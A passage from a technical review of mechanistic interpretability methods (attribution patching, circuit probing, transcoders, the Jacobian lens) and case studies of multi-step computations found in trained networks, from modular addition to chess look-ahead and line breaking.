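Attribution patching replaces thousands of runs with an estimate. If L is the logit difference, the estimated effect of patching a connection is

(s_corrupted − s_clean) · ∂L/∂r

The gradient ∂L/∂r gives the rate at which L changes as the receiver's input changes. The researcher can score all the connections using one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest scores and runs the resulting circuit to check it.

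The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate throughout the patch, so even its sign can be wrong. In the first XOR network with a = 1, for example, patching b from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. But before the patch, the input to the ReLU unit is exactly zero, where software normally sets the slope to zero. The gradient therefore leaves out the unit's effect, and the estimated change is an increase of 1.

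Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two inputs. In the XOR network, the slope is −1 at b = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the average gives the correct change of −1. Hanna and colleagues applied this idea to connections in 2024. Using five points takes about five times as many backward passes, but still far fewer runs than testing each connection separately. Patching the most important connections directly is still worthwhile, because the average can also be wrong when the output changes sharply between points.

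### Circuit probing

Lepori and colleagues' circuit probing starts from a named variable and looks for the weights that compute it. The researcher supplies inputs labelled with the variable and chooses one attention or MLP block. The method then:

1. freezes the model's weights and gives each neuron in the block an adjustable switch;
2. trains the switches so that the block's outputs are close together when the variable has the same value and far apart when it differs;
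3. penalises the number of active neurons, to keep the circuit small;
4. tests the selected neurons on new inputs by comparing their output with one reference example for each value;
5. turns off the selected neurons in the full model and measures the effect on its answers.

In one experiment, a network had to compute a² + b, again taking the remainder after dividing by 113. Linear probes recovered both a² and b² perfectly from the trained network, although the task does not require b². Circuit probing scored 54.9% for b². This is close to the 50% we would expect if the neurons only identified b, because two values of b usually give the same square and the reference example covers only one of them. Boundless DAS found no causal role for b².

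The methods also gave different results during training. Linear probes could decode a² almost from the start. Circuit probing accuracy rose gradually and passed 90% before epoch 10,000, while the network reached near-perfect accuracy on new examples only around epoch 17,500. From linear probing alone, a reader would conclude that the network represented a² throughout training, when early in training it may have represented little more than the identity of a.

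Ablation does not always confirm what a circuit computes. Turning off the neurons selected for b² destroyed the network's performance, even though those neurons did not compute b². Training the switches can select neurons that matter for some other reason, so a high score on new inputs and a causal effect are both necessary. Swapping the variable's value would be stronger evidence, but Lepori and colleagues cannot yet do this because they do not know how the outputs of several circuits in one block combine.

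In a network trained on two arithmetic tasks, turning off the circuit for a variable that both tasks needed reduced accuracy to about 4% on each. Turning off the circuit for the first task's own variable reduced accuracy to 3.2% on that task and 28.1% on the other. Turning off the circuit for the second task's own variable reduced accuracy to 4.8% on that task and 48% on the other. The circuits were therefore partly separate, though the researchers removed only the weights in the one part of the attention block where the circuits differed.

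In GPT-2 small, circuit probing found neurons in the layer 6 attention block that track whether a subject is singular or plural. Turning them off made the model worse at choosing between "is" and "are", while turning off the same number of random neurons did not. The same search found no circuit for this task in GPT-2 medium, but Lepori and colleagues do not treat a failed search as evidence that a model lacks the computation.

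### Finding a variable nobody has named

| Method | What the researcher supplies | Cost | Can it find an unnamed variable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path patching | Pairs of inputs and a receiver to start from | One run per connection | It finds the connection, but not what it carries |
| ACDC | Pairs of inputs and a threshold | Up to one run per connection | As above |
| Attribution patching | Pairs of inputs | Two forward runs and one backward pass | As above, with estimated effects |
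| Attribution with integrated gradients | Pairs of inputs | A few forward and backward passes | As above, with better estimates |
| Circuit probing | Labels for a proposed variable | A training run for each variable and block | No |

The first four methods can find a component that nobody suspected, as long as the clean and corrupted inputs differ in the variable it carries. The researcher must then work out what that variable is, for example by finding inputs that give the component the same output. Circuit probing is useful when the researcher already has a candidate variable but doesn't know which weights compute it.

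### Choosing units

Attention heads and MLP layers are the easiest units to search. GPT-2 small has only 156 of them, and a researcher can patch them without training anything else. But a connection between two heads can carry several variables at once, so finding it may not reveal the algorithm.

Neurons give a finer division, with 36,864 in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. They are exact parts of the network, so a circuit made of neurons involves no approximation until the researcher removes some of them. But many neurons respond to inputs that seem unrelated, and one variable can be spread over many neurons.

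Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this by using learned features as the units. They are unsupervised, so they may reveal a variable that no researcher has proposed. But an autoencoder describes a state, not the computation that produced it. If an MLP lies between two sets of features, the strength of the connection between a feature in one set and a feature in the other changes with the input.

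A transcoder is a similar network that takes an MLP's input and predicts its output. It replaces the MLP with a much larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Suppose feature i has strength f_i and writes along direction d_i, and a later feature j reads along direction e_j. The direct contribution of i to j at the same position is then

f_i(d_i · e_j)

apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. Only f_i depends on the input, so the product d_i · e_j gives a fixed connection that a researcher can inspect. An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens through the active features to the answer, and removes the weakest. This can expose unnamed intermediate variables, provided that the transcoder has learned features for them.

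The graph describes a replacement model that differs from the original. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers reported that their largest set of transcoders for an 18-layer model matched the original's top next-word prediction on about half of a varied set of prompts. To make a graph match the original on a given prompt, they add the transcoders' errors back in. The graph doesn't show what produces these errors, so any part of the algorithm that passes through them stays hidden.

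Attribution graphs of this kind also freeze the attention weights, so they show what information an attention head moved but not why it attended to that position. In the bracket transformers, the crucial step was choosing which position to attend to, which such a graph would hold fixed. The researcher therefore has to patch the queries and keys separately, and to test the important features in the original model.

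### Are neurons already interpretable?

In October 2026, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of this extra machinery may be unnecessary. In Cammarata's view, most neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions acquired them by extending a pattern to neighbouring cases. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata disputes the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, under which a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron when they rarely interfere.

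Researchers could interpret almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model. After Cammarata improved the model's architecture, without changing its size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata looked separately at each neuron's positive and negative activations. About 90% of these had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. These shares depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job.

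A technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many MLPs, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Most of the neurons had either a single function or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

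The researchers then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they studied and tested the descriptions' predictions. A judge model that saw only a description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, though, since a passage about Colorado is much easier to tell from random text than from a passage about a neighbouring state. Simulated activations also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating a neuron. This result is more relevant to circuit research because it tests an effect on the model. The simulation covered only strong activations, so weak ones could still carry important variables.

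inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. Goodfire had kept 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts and left another expert, which is always active, unchanged. The largest Gemma 3 model, which has no separate experts, needed 21.5% of its neurons for each token. The smallest needed 37.9%, but because the largest has many more neurons, it needed about 20 times as many. Larger models may thus be sparser in percentage terms and still have larger circuits to trace.

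Other researchers objected to the essay before the technical paper appeared. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how leading models work, and objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the state of the field.

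The November results address part of Potts's objection, since descriptions that predict and partly replace neuron activations are more than a hunch. The results do much less to address Hilton's objection, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata accepts that the importance of combinations is still an open question. For a flagged state, neurons are now a reasonable first choice of unit in the MLPs, but attention can move a variable that no single neuron represents.

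### Training models to have small circuits

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are small from the start. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained weight-sparse transformers, in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has few possible connections. For a chosen task, they looked for the smallest set of units that still performed well when they fixed all the others at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar overall prediction error.

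One circuit closes a quotation in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP computes whether a token is a quotation mark and whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first of these intermediate variables to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text. In this circuit, a researcher can read the variables and their connections from the weights.

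Training a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as training an ordinary model of similar ability, and the researchers had not kept circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A researcher can use a sparse model to find a candidate algorithm for a mismatch in an existing model, but must still test it in the existing model, which may solve the task differently.

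### The Jacobian lens

Unlike an ordinary probe, the Jacobian lens finds directions according to their effect on what the model later outputs. Anthropic's researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, they calculate how a small change to the residual stream would change the final residual stream at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

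J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The Jacobian lens multiplies an activation h by J to translate it into the form used at the final layer. The model's output layer then scores every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens is the special case that omits J and assumes that directions mean the same thing at every layer. The two methods give similar results in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens can also recover meaningful words in earlier layers.

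The lens scores the whole vocabulary, so it can reveal an intermediate variable that nobody has named. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about 71% of the model's depth. The next intermediate result, 42, reached the top at about 79%, and the answer, 49, did so only in the final layers. Patching confirmed that each number affected the calculation at the depth where it ranked first.

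Averaging can also hide a computation, so the Jacobian lens, like a linear probe, can fail when an important nonlinear step comes later in the network. In the first XOR network, the slope of the output with respect to each bit is 1 on three inputs and −1 on (1, 1), using the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at zero. The average slope is ½, so the lens would score the state (a, b) as (a + b)/2. That score is highest for (1, 1), where the correct output is 0.

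### What the J-space experiments found

Anthropic's researchers call the direction for each token a J-lens vector. The J-space is the set of activations that are positively weighted sums of a small number of these vectors, typically no more than 25. Each activation has a component in the J-space, and these components never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in activations.

The researchers tested whether this small component matters using 90 questions whose answers depend on an unstated intermediate fact. They built a probe for that fact from differences between average activations, then split the probe's direction into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance. In each intervention, they swapped one intermediate concept for another.

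| What the researchers exchanged | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors for the two concepts | 60% |
| The J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| The remainder of the probe | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space values held fixed | 6% |

Most of the probe's direction was therefore readable but had little effect of its own. The effect this part did have came mostly from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. A single probe direction can thus contain a mismatch between readability and causal effect, which a researcher who tests only the whole direction would miss.

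The researchers chose these directions to affect the output, so they are likely to do so. The more informative result is that exchanging the intermediate concept worked earlier than exchanging the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers used the concept to compute the answer, and that the concept's vector did not simply contain the answer already.

The causal effect also depended on the task. Claude was given eight passages whose language the prompt did not state, and had to name the language, use it to answer a question, or continue the text. The language's name appeared in the lens at similar rates in all three tasks. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space changed Claude's answers in the first two tasks, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish, so it did not use that representation to choose which language to write in.

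In another task, the model had to break lines at the right width. While the model continued the text, the character count almost never appeared in the lens, and changing the count there did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the count directly, it appeared in the lens, and changing it changed the answer. A word's absence from the lens is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information.

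Anthropic's summary *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) reports that removing the most active J-space contents reduced performance on multi-step reasoning to near zero. The model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. This makes the J-space a promising place to look for the intermediate variables of a multi-step computation, at least in large language models.

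The lens suggests what a state contains, but tracing the circuit still requires path patching or another method to find which components wrote that content and which ones use it. The lens also has only one vector per token, so it may miss concepts that have no single-token name. When the researchers swapped countries, months, animals or number words across 16 kinds of question, the answer changed as predicted in 76 of 192 trials, and number words were among the least successful. The researchers also could not interpret most readings from the first third of the model.

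### The comparison on Minerva-7B

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) compared the Jacobian lens with a linear probe on Minerva-7B-Instruct, a language model trained on Italian and English. They gave the model false statements about 25 facts, each in five wordings. The model accepted the falsehood for 18 facts when the question presupposed it, as in asking for the population of "London, capital of France", and for one to four facts with the other wordings.

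In 25 of the model's 29 errors, the correct name was among the top ten tokens in the lens between layers 19 and 29. In these 25 cases, the researchers removed the direction of the false name from all those layers. Two human annotators, who did not know which intervention had produced each answer, judged that this corrected 11 answers and that removing a random direction corrected none.

A linear probe trained on 640 prompts about other facts distinguished true premises from false ones with 0.77 accuracy at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction between layers 19 and 29 corrected none of the 25 answers and changed only three outputs. Davide and Collovà conclude that linear decodability does not imply causal control.

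The result fits that conclusion, but the comparison favours the lens. The probe was most accurate at layer 10, while the intervention began at layer 19, where probe accuracy had fallen to about 0.61. The two directions also represent different variables, since the lens direction stands for a particular false name and the probe's direction separates true premises from false ones. Removing the model's information about whether a premise is false would not necessarily help it correct the premise.

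Removing a name's direction can also work by making that name harder to output. When the researchers removed the direction of the correct name from 116 correct answers, the name disappeared from 99 of them. The corrections therefore show that removing the false name's direction is a useful way to change the answer, but they don't show that the researchers found the step at which the model starts treating the falsehood as true.

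The Jacobian correction did not improve the intervention. On an automatic check, removing the false name's direction from the model's unmodified output layer restored the correct name in 12 cases, compared with 13 for the lens. The lens found the correct name in four more of the 29 errors, but the sample is too small to establish a difference. A fairer test of the probe would move its coordinate at layer 10 from "false premise" to "true premise", and back, then check whether the model's treatment of the premise changes as predicted.

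## Multi-step computations found so far, and what led to them

The table covers seven well-known cases in which researchers worked out at least part of a multi-step computation. None of the searches began with a mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect, though some should have if mismatches expose hidden circuits, as Huang and Chang claim. The strongest evidence in these cases came from agreement between the two, when researchers could read an intermediate variable and changing it altered the output as predicted.

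| Task | Intermediate variable | What probes or other readouts showed | What interventions showed | How complete is the account? | Was a mismatch the clue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Sine and cosine of w(a + b) | Ten directions in the MLP match these terms closely | The network needs those directions and almost nothing else | Nearly complete, for a one-layer network | No, periodic activations were |
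| Arithmetic with days and months | The starting day or month, as a point on a circle | Learned features form circles | Moving the point changes the answer | The later steps are in doubt | No, clusters of features were |
| Two-hop recall | The state, Texas | "Texas" features are active | Swapping in California gives Sacramento | Partial, for single prompts | No, an attribution graph was |
| Chess | The player's next move but one | A probe predicts it with 92% accuracy | Changing its target square affects the current move | A few attention heads | No, researchers set out to test for look-ahead |
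| Sokoban | The planned direction of each push | Probes read the plan square by square | Writing in another plan redirects the agent | Partial, with some steps read from the weights | No, signs of planning in the agent's play were |
| Breaking lines of text | Characters used and characters left | The count lies on a curve | Changing the count changes where lines break | Most of the main steps | No, features and attribution graphs were |
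| Completing sentences from an artificial grammar | Hidden grammatical symbols | Deeper symbols become readable later in training | Not tested | The order of the steps only | No, plateaus in the training curve were |

### Modular addition

Addition modulo p wraps around to 0 after p − 1, like a clock with p hours, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. Its input was "a b =", and it gave the answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised these first, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

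The trained network adds by rotating around circles:

1. For a whole number k, called the frequency, let w = 2πk/p. The embedding turns a into the point (cos wa, sin wa), and does the same for b.
2. Attention and the MLP multiply these coordinates and combine the products:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

3. The output weights give each possible answer c the score

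   cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and picks the answer with the highest total.

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when w(a + b − c) is a whole number of turns, which happens only if c equals a + b modulo p.

To work out 5 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1, start with the two points. The number 5 becomes (−0.223, −0.975) and 4 becomes (−0.901, −0.434). The products then give

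cos(9w) = 0.200 − 0.423 = −0.223

sin(9w) = 0.878 + 0.097 = 0.975

This is also the point for the number 2, since 9 and 2 are the same hour on a seven-hour clock. The table shows the score of each possible answer.

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total for k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

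Any single frequency is enough to find the answer, but modulo 113 it would score the right answer only 0.0015 above the next best. Combining several frequencies widens this gap, because they all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere. The network in the main experiment used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Nanda and colleagues found that the weights from the MLP to the output use almost only ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of five frequencies. For each frequency w, cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the activations along these directions. Keeping only the ten directions halved the network's loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

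The account of the neurons is not quite complete. A simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained over 85% of the variance for 433 of the 512 MLP neurons. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials, while leaving the other 79 unchanged, increased the loss by only 3%. The researchers fitted the polynomials to the neurons' activations, so the polynomials describe what the neurons compute but don't explain how ReLU produces it.

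According to the paper's contribution statement, Tom Lieberum found the "surprising periodicity" inside the network and Neel Nanda worked out the algorithm from the weights. The main tool was the Fourier transform, which rewrites a function as a sum of waves. Written this way, the embedding had substantial components at only six of 56 frequencies.

### What a probe for the sum would find

We can also work out from the algorithm what a linear probe for the sum would have shown at each stage, if someone had looked for a mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect instead.

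| Stage | What the state holds | Linear classifier for the sum |
|---|---|---|
| The position of a or b, before attention | One of the two inputs | Chance |
| The equals sign, if attention only adds the inputs together | Terms in a plus terms in b | Chance |
| The equals sign, after the trained attention | The inputs and some products | Possibly above chance |
| The MLP neurons | Sine and cosine of w(a + b) | Nearly 100% |

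At the position of a, the classifier fails because every sum is equally likely whatever a is. Adding the two inputs does not help, because for any fixed a, cos(w(a + b)) averages to zero over all values of b. The target therefore has no covariance with any function of a alone, and the same is true for b. Logistic regression on all pairs would give every sum the same probability, as it did for XOR. The trained attention may do slightly better because two of its four heads have attention weights that depend on the inputs, and multiplying those weights by the values already produces some of the products.

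Replacing *a* always changes the right answer, so the early states are causal but not decodable. This mismatch correctly places the missing computation between the inputs and the MLP's output. But it would also appear on the training pairs early in training, when the network had only memorised them, so a researcher couldn't tell from the mismatch whether to look for rotations or a lookup table.

The choice of target matters even at the MLP, where the network has already computed the sum. Suppose a researcher uses linear regression to predict the sum as an ordinary number from 0 to 112. About 61% of that number's variance is in the slowest wave, k = 1, which the network does not use, and only about 0.6% is in the five frequencies it does use. A regression on the ten sine and cosine directions for those frequencies would therefore fail almost completely, even though the output weights recover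 the right answer from the same directions. Other activity in the MLP might raise the score, but the researcher could easily conclude that the MLP does not contain the sum. The sensible probe target is the sine and cosine of w(a + b), but the researcher has to know the frequencies to choose it.

### Different circuits for similar arithmetic

Later work named this algorithm the Clock. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes several follow-up studies in which networks with different training settings learned different circuits for the same task. One alternative, called Pizza, also starts from circular inputs but combines them differently. So even a nearly complete account of one trained network may not describe another that gives the same answers.

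Multiplication modulo p looked much less orderly, because its embeddings used all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the wrong choice of waves. Modulo 7, every number except 0 is a power of 3:

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3, modulo 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Nonzero numbers modulo 7 can be written as powers of 3, so multiplying them amounts to adding exponents. For example, 5 is 3^5 and 4 is 3^4 modulo 7, so their product has exponent 5 + 4 = 9. The powers repeat every six steps, so this is the same as exponent 3, which gives 6. When the researchers used waves suited to these exponents (the discrete logarithms), the embedding had only a few frequencies and the neurons fell into clear groups.

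As with the colours of Othello discs, the network's code looked simple once researchers described it in the right terms. The clue was that the network worked even though an analysis had found no simple structure in it. This resembles a mismatch between probe accuracy and causal effect, but it could be seen without comparing a probe with an intervention.

### Circular days and months

Some calendar questions involve modular arithmetic. If Monday is 0, Saturday is 5, and four days after Saturday is 9 modulo 7, which is 2, or Wednesday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 represents days, months and the years of the twentieth century in circles, and that Mistral 7B does the same for days and months.

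They came to the arithmetic while looking for features that need more than one dimension. They define these as features that no rotation or shift can split into statistically independent parts, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like dog breeds. A circle meets this definition because its two coordinates constrain each other and are active together.

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders in their search. Two perpendicular directions can describe every point on a circle, but nearly every point needs both. An autoencoder uses fewer features at a time by learning many directions around the circle, each for a few nearby points. The researchers therefore grouped features that pointed in similar directions, reconstructed the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal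 components because the first reflected how strongly the feature was active.

They then tested the circles on calendar questions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Intervening on the circle for the starting day or month changed the models' answers, which is good evidence that the models use it.

It is weaker evidence for how they add. Any algorithm has to start from the right month, so moving that month around its circle should change the answer even if the model doesn't add by rotation. Feucht and colleagues ran a causal search in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B and found evidence of base-10 addition instead. Six months after August would then be 8 + 6 = 14, which the model must convert to February. In the Clock algorithm, 14 and 2 are the same point, so an intermediate state that distinguishes them would count against rotation. The two studies are compatible if the model stores months in a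 circle but adds them in another form.

### Two-hop recall

Completing "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced both steps in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with an attribution graph. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin".

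The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This directly tests whether the model uses the state to find the capital. If the "Texas" features only stored the answer for Dallas, replacing them with "California" features would not be expected to produce "Sacramento".

The graph also contained a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a learned association. A mismatch at the start could appear on either route, as in the earlier example of the capital of France, so it could not distinguish them. Only swapping the middle step shows that the model uses Texas.

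Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even the successful examples leave parts of the mechanism unexplained. A model that uses a two-hop circuit on one prompt may use a different circuit on another.

A model can know both facts and still fail to chain them. Each layer of a transformer runs only once for each token, so if the model identifies the middle entity too late, the layers that could look up the next fact have already run. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) could often decode the middle entity even when the model got the final answer wrong. They then copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and ran the model again. For some models, this could correct more than half of the wrong answers.

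Here a gap between what a state contained and how the model used it helped to locate a fault, which is the closest any of these studies came to Huang and Chang's proposal. But the researchers had already hypothesized the two-step route, so the gap showed where the route failed, not that it existed. The success rate also rests on a lenient criterion, since an answer counted as corrected if any of many combinations of layers worked.

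*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes a related failure, involving second facts used in combinations unlike those in training, to a "layer-wise mismatch between representation and reasoning". The mismatch is between where in the network two steps happen, not between probe accuracy and causal effect.

### Look-ahead in chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether the network also looks ahead on its own in a single forward pass. The network is a transformer with one token position for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers knew where information about a future move was likely to be.

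"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" studied Leela on puzzles in which the player moves, the opponent replies and the player moves again. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but barely affected a weaker network. They then patched Leela's activations between the two versions, one square at a time. The activations on the square where the player's second move would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move, even though no piece would go there until later.

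Some attention heads also moved information from the squares of later moves to the squares of earlier moves, and blocking this flow made the network play worse. In positions where Leela found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

The probe and the interventions agree here, since the probe can read the future move and intervening on that move's square affects the current move. The researchers chose puzzles with forced sequences, where look-ahead should matter most, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions. The results also don't show how the network finds the future move or whether it compares several lines of play, as a search program would.

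### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto goals but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network to play without giving it a model of the rules or a search procedure. The network solved more levels when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it used the time to plan.

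Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The network's state keeps the layout of the board, so they could train linear probes on each square. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. Together, the predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The map became more accurate as the network ran for longer, and adding the probes' vectors to the network's state at chosen squares could make the agent follow a different route.

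In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues worked out part of the planning procedure from the weights of a similar network. Some channels (layers of the state with one number per square) each represent a push in one direction. The weights between them extend a planned path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals. At an obstacle, negative values spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

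This goes further than the chess result because it explains how the network extends a plan and how it discards a bad one. The explanation is still partial, and it was easier to find because the network stores its plan on a map of the board. Language models have no such map, so a researcher would have to work out where a plan might be stored before training the probes.

### Counting characters to break lines

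When a language model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it must add up the lengths of the tokens on the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and compare the space left with the length of the next word.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, October 2025). They began with learned features and attribution graphs. Some features were each active only for one range of character counts, and together these ranges covered the line. In activation space, the counts formed a curve (a one-dimensional manifold) that twisted through a small number of dimensions.

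A curve helps because attention compares vectors by multiplying them. If the model stored the count i and the width n as plain numbers, their product would be largest when both were large, not when they were close. On a circle, a simplified version of the curve, the model can store them as

(cos wi, sin wi) and (cos wn, sin wn)

An attention head can rotate the first vector by m steps before comparing it with the second. The match is then

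cos(w(i + m − n))

If the whole line takes up less than one turn, this is highest when n − i = m, meaning exactly m characters are left. Several heads with different values of m can together estimate the space remaining. The formula is almost the same as the one for scoring answers in modular addition, but it detects a distance instead of a sum.

The final step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. The model represents these two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions. On a plot with one on each axis, a straight line separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, so later components can tell them apart with a weighted sum.

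When the researchers altered the count along this curve, the predicted line breaks changed. They also used the mechanism to predict that characters which attract the counting heads' attention for some other reason would disrupt the count. Inserting "@@", which has a special meaning in some diff formats, did disrupt it. This successful prediction about unfamiliar inputs is stronger evidence for the mechanism than a good fit to the examples that suggested it.

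Several heads compute the count together, each contributing part of the curve, so a researcher who examined one head at a time could miss the computation. The choice of readout also matters. A researcher who had only the null result for line breaks from Anthropic's later J-space experiments could have missed the computation, because the model carries it out in other directions.

### Inside-outside parsing

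A sentence can be ambiguous until the reader has seen enough of it. Inside-outside is a standard algorithm for combining the possible readings. It assumes a grammar in which each hidden symbol expands into smaller symbols, and these eventually into words. The inside pass works upwards from the words and computes, for each stretch of text and each symbol z that might have produced it,

P(words in the stretch | z)

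The outside pass works downwards and computes

P(all the other words, z)

For a missing word, the second quantity, divided by its total over all possible words, gives the best possible prediction.

Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained small transformers to predict the last word of sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar had three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level. Each symbol could expand into two or three others, so there were 1,872 possible tree shapes. All the test sentences had the largest shape, which has 27 words and occurs in about one in 8,000 training sentences.

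The clue to the steps came from the loss, which fell in stages with flat periods between them. Parley could calculate where some of these plateaus should be. If a network uses only the two preceding words and knows that the last three words belong together, about two candidates remain for the last one, giving a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. If the tree shape is unknown, the last word might instead belong to a two-word group. The loss then rises to

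ln 2 + ¾ ln 2 = 1.21

The transformer's loss levelled off near the higher value before falling to the lower one. According to Parley, the network had learned to recognise the group of three words just before the final group, which made it more likely that the final group also had three.

Linear probes supported this order. The hidden symbol for the preceding group became readable first, then the one for the group before that, and finally a symbol higher in the tree that covers the first nine words. In networks with 6 and 12 layers, that last symbol was readable by about the middle layer. A probe for the missing word kept improving through the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass.

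The probes for hidden symbols used only sentences with the largest tree shape, in which the position of every group is fixed. At most 128 three-word groups are legal, and the 6-layer network has 512-dimensional activations. A probe might therefore learn to assign the right symbol to each group even if the network had not yet computed the group boundaries. The lower scores at early checkpoints make it unlikely that the architecture alone explains the result, but they don't show that the trained network has computed these boundaries.

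Parley reports no interventions on the hidden symbols, so we don't know whether there is a gap between probe accuracy and causal effect, or whether the network uses the symbols at all. To test this, a researcher could copy the part of the state that seems to hold the nine-word symbol into a run on another sentence. If the network performs the outside pass, its prediction should change to fit the new symbol under the grammar's rules.

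### How far this reaches in frontier models

The largest model in the table is Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. For more recent models, the evidence described here is mainly individual intermediate values, such as the 21 and 42 that the Jacobian lens found while Claude Opus 4.5 did a calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a version of the lens that finds such values more reliably, but finding them does not show which components turn one value into the next.

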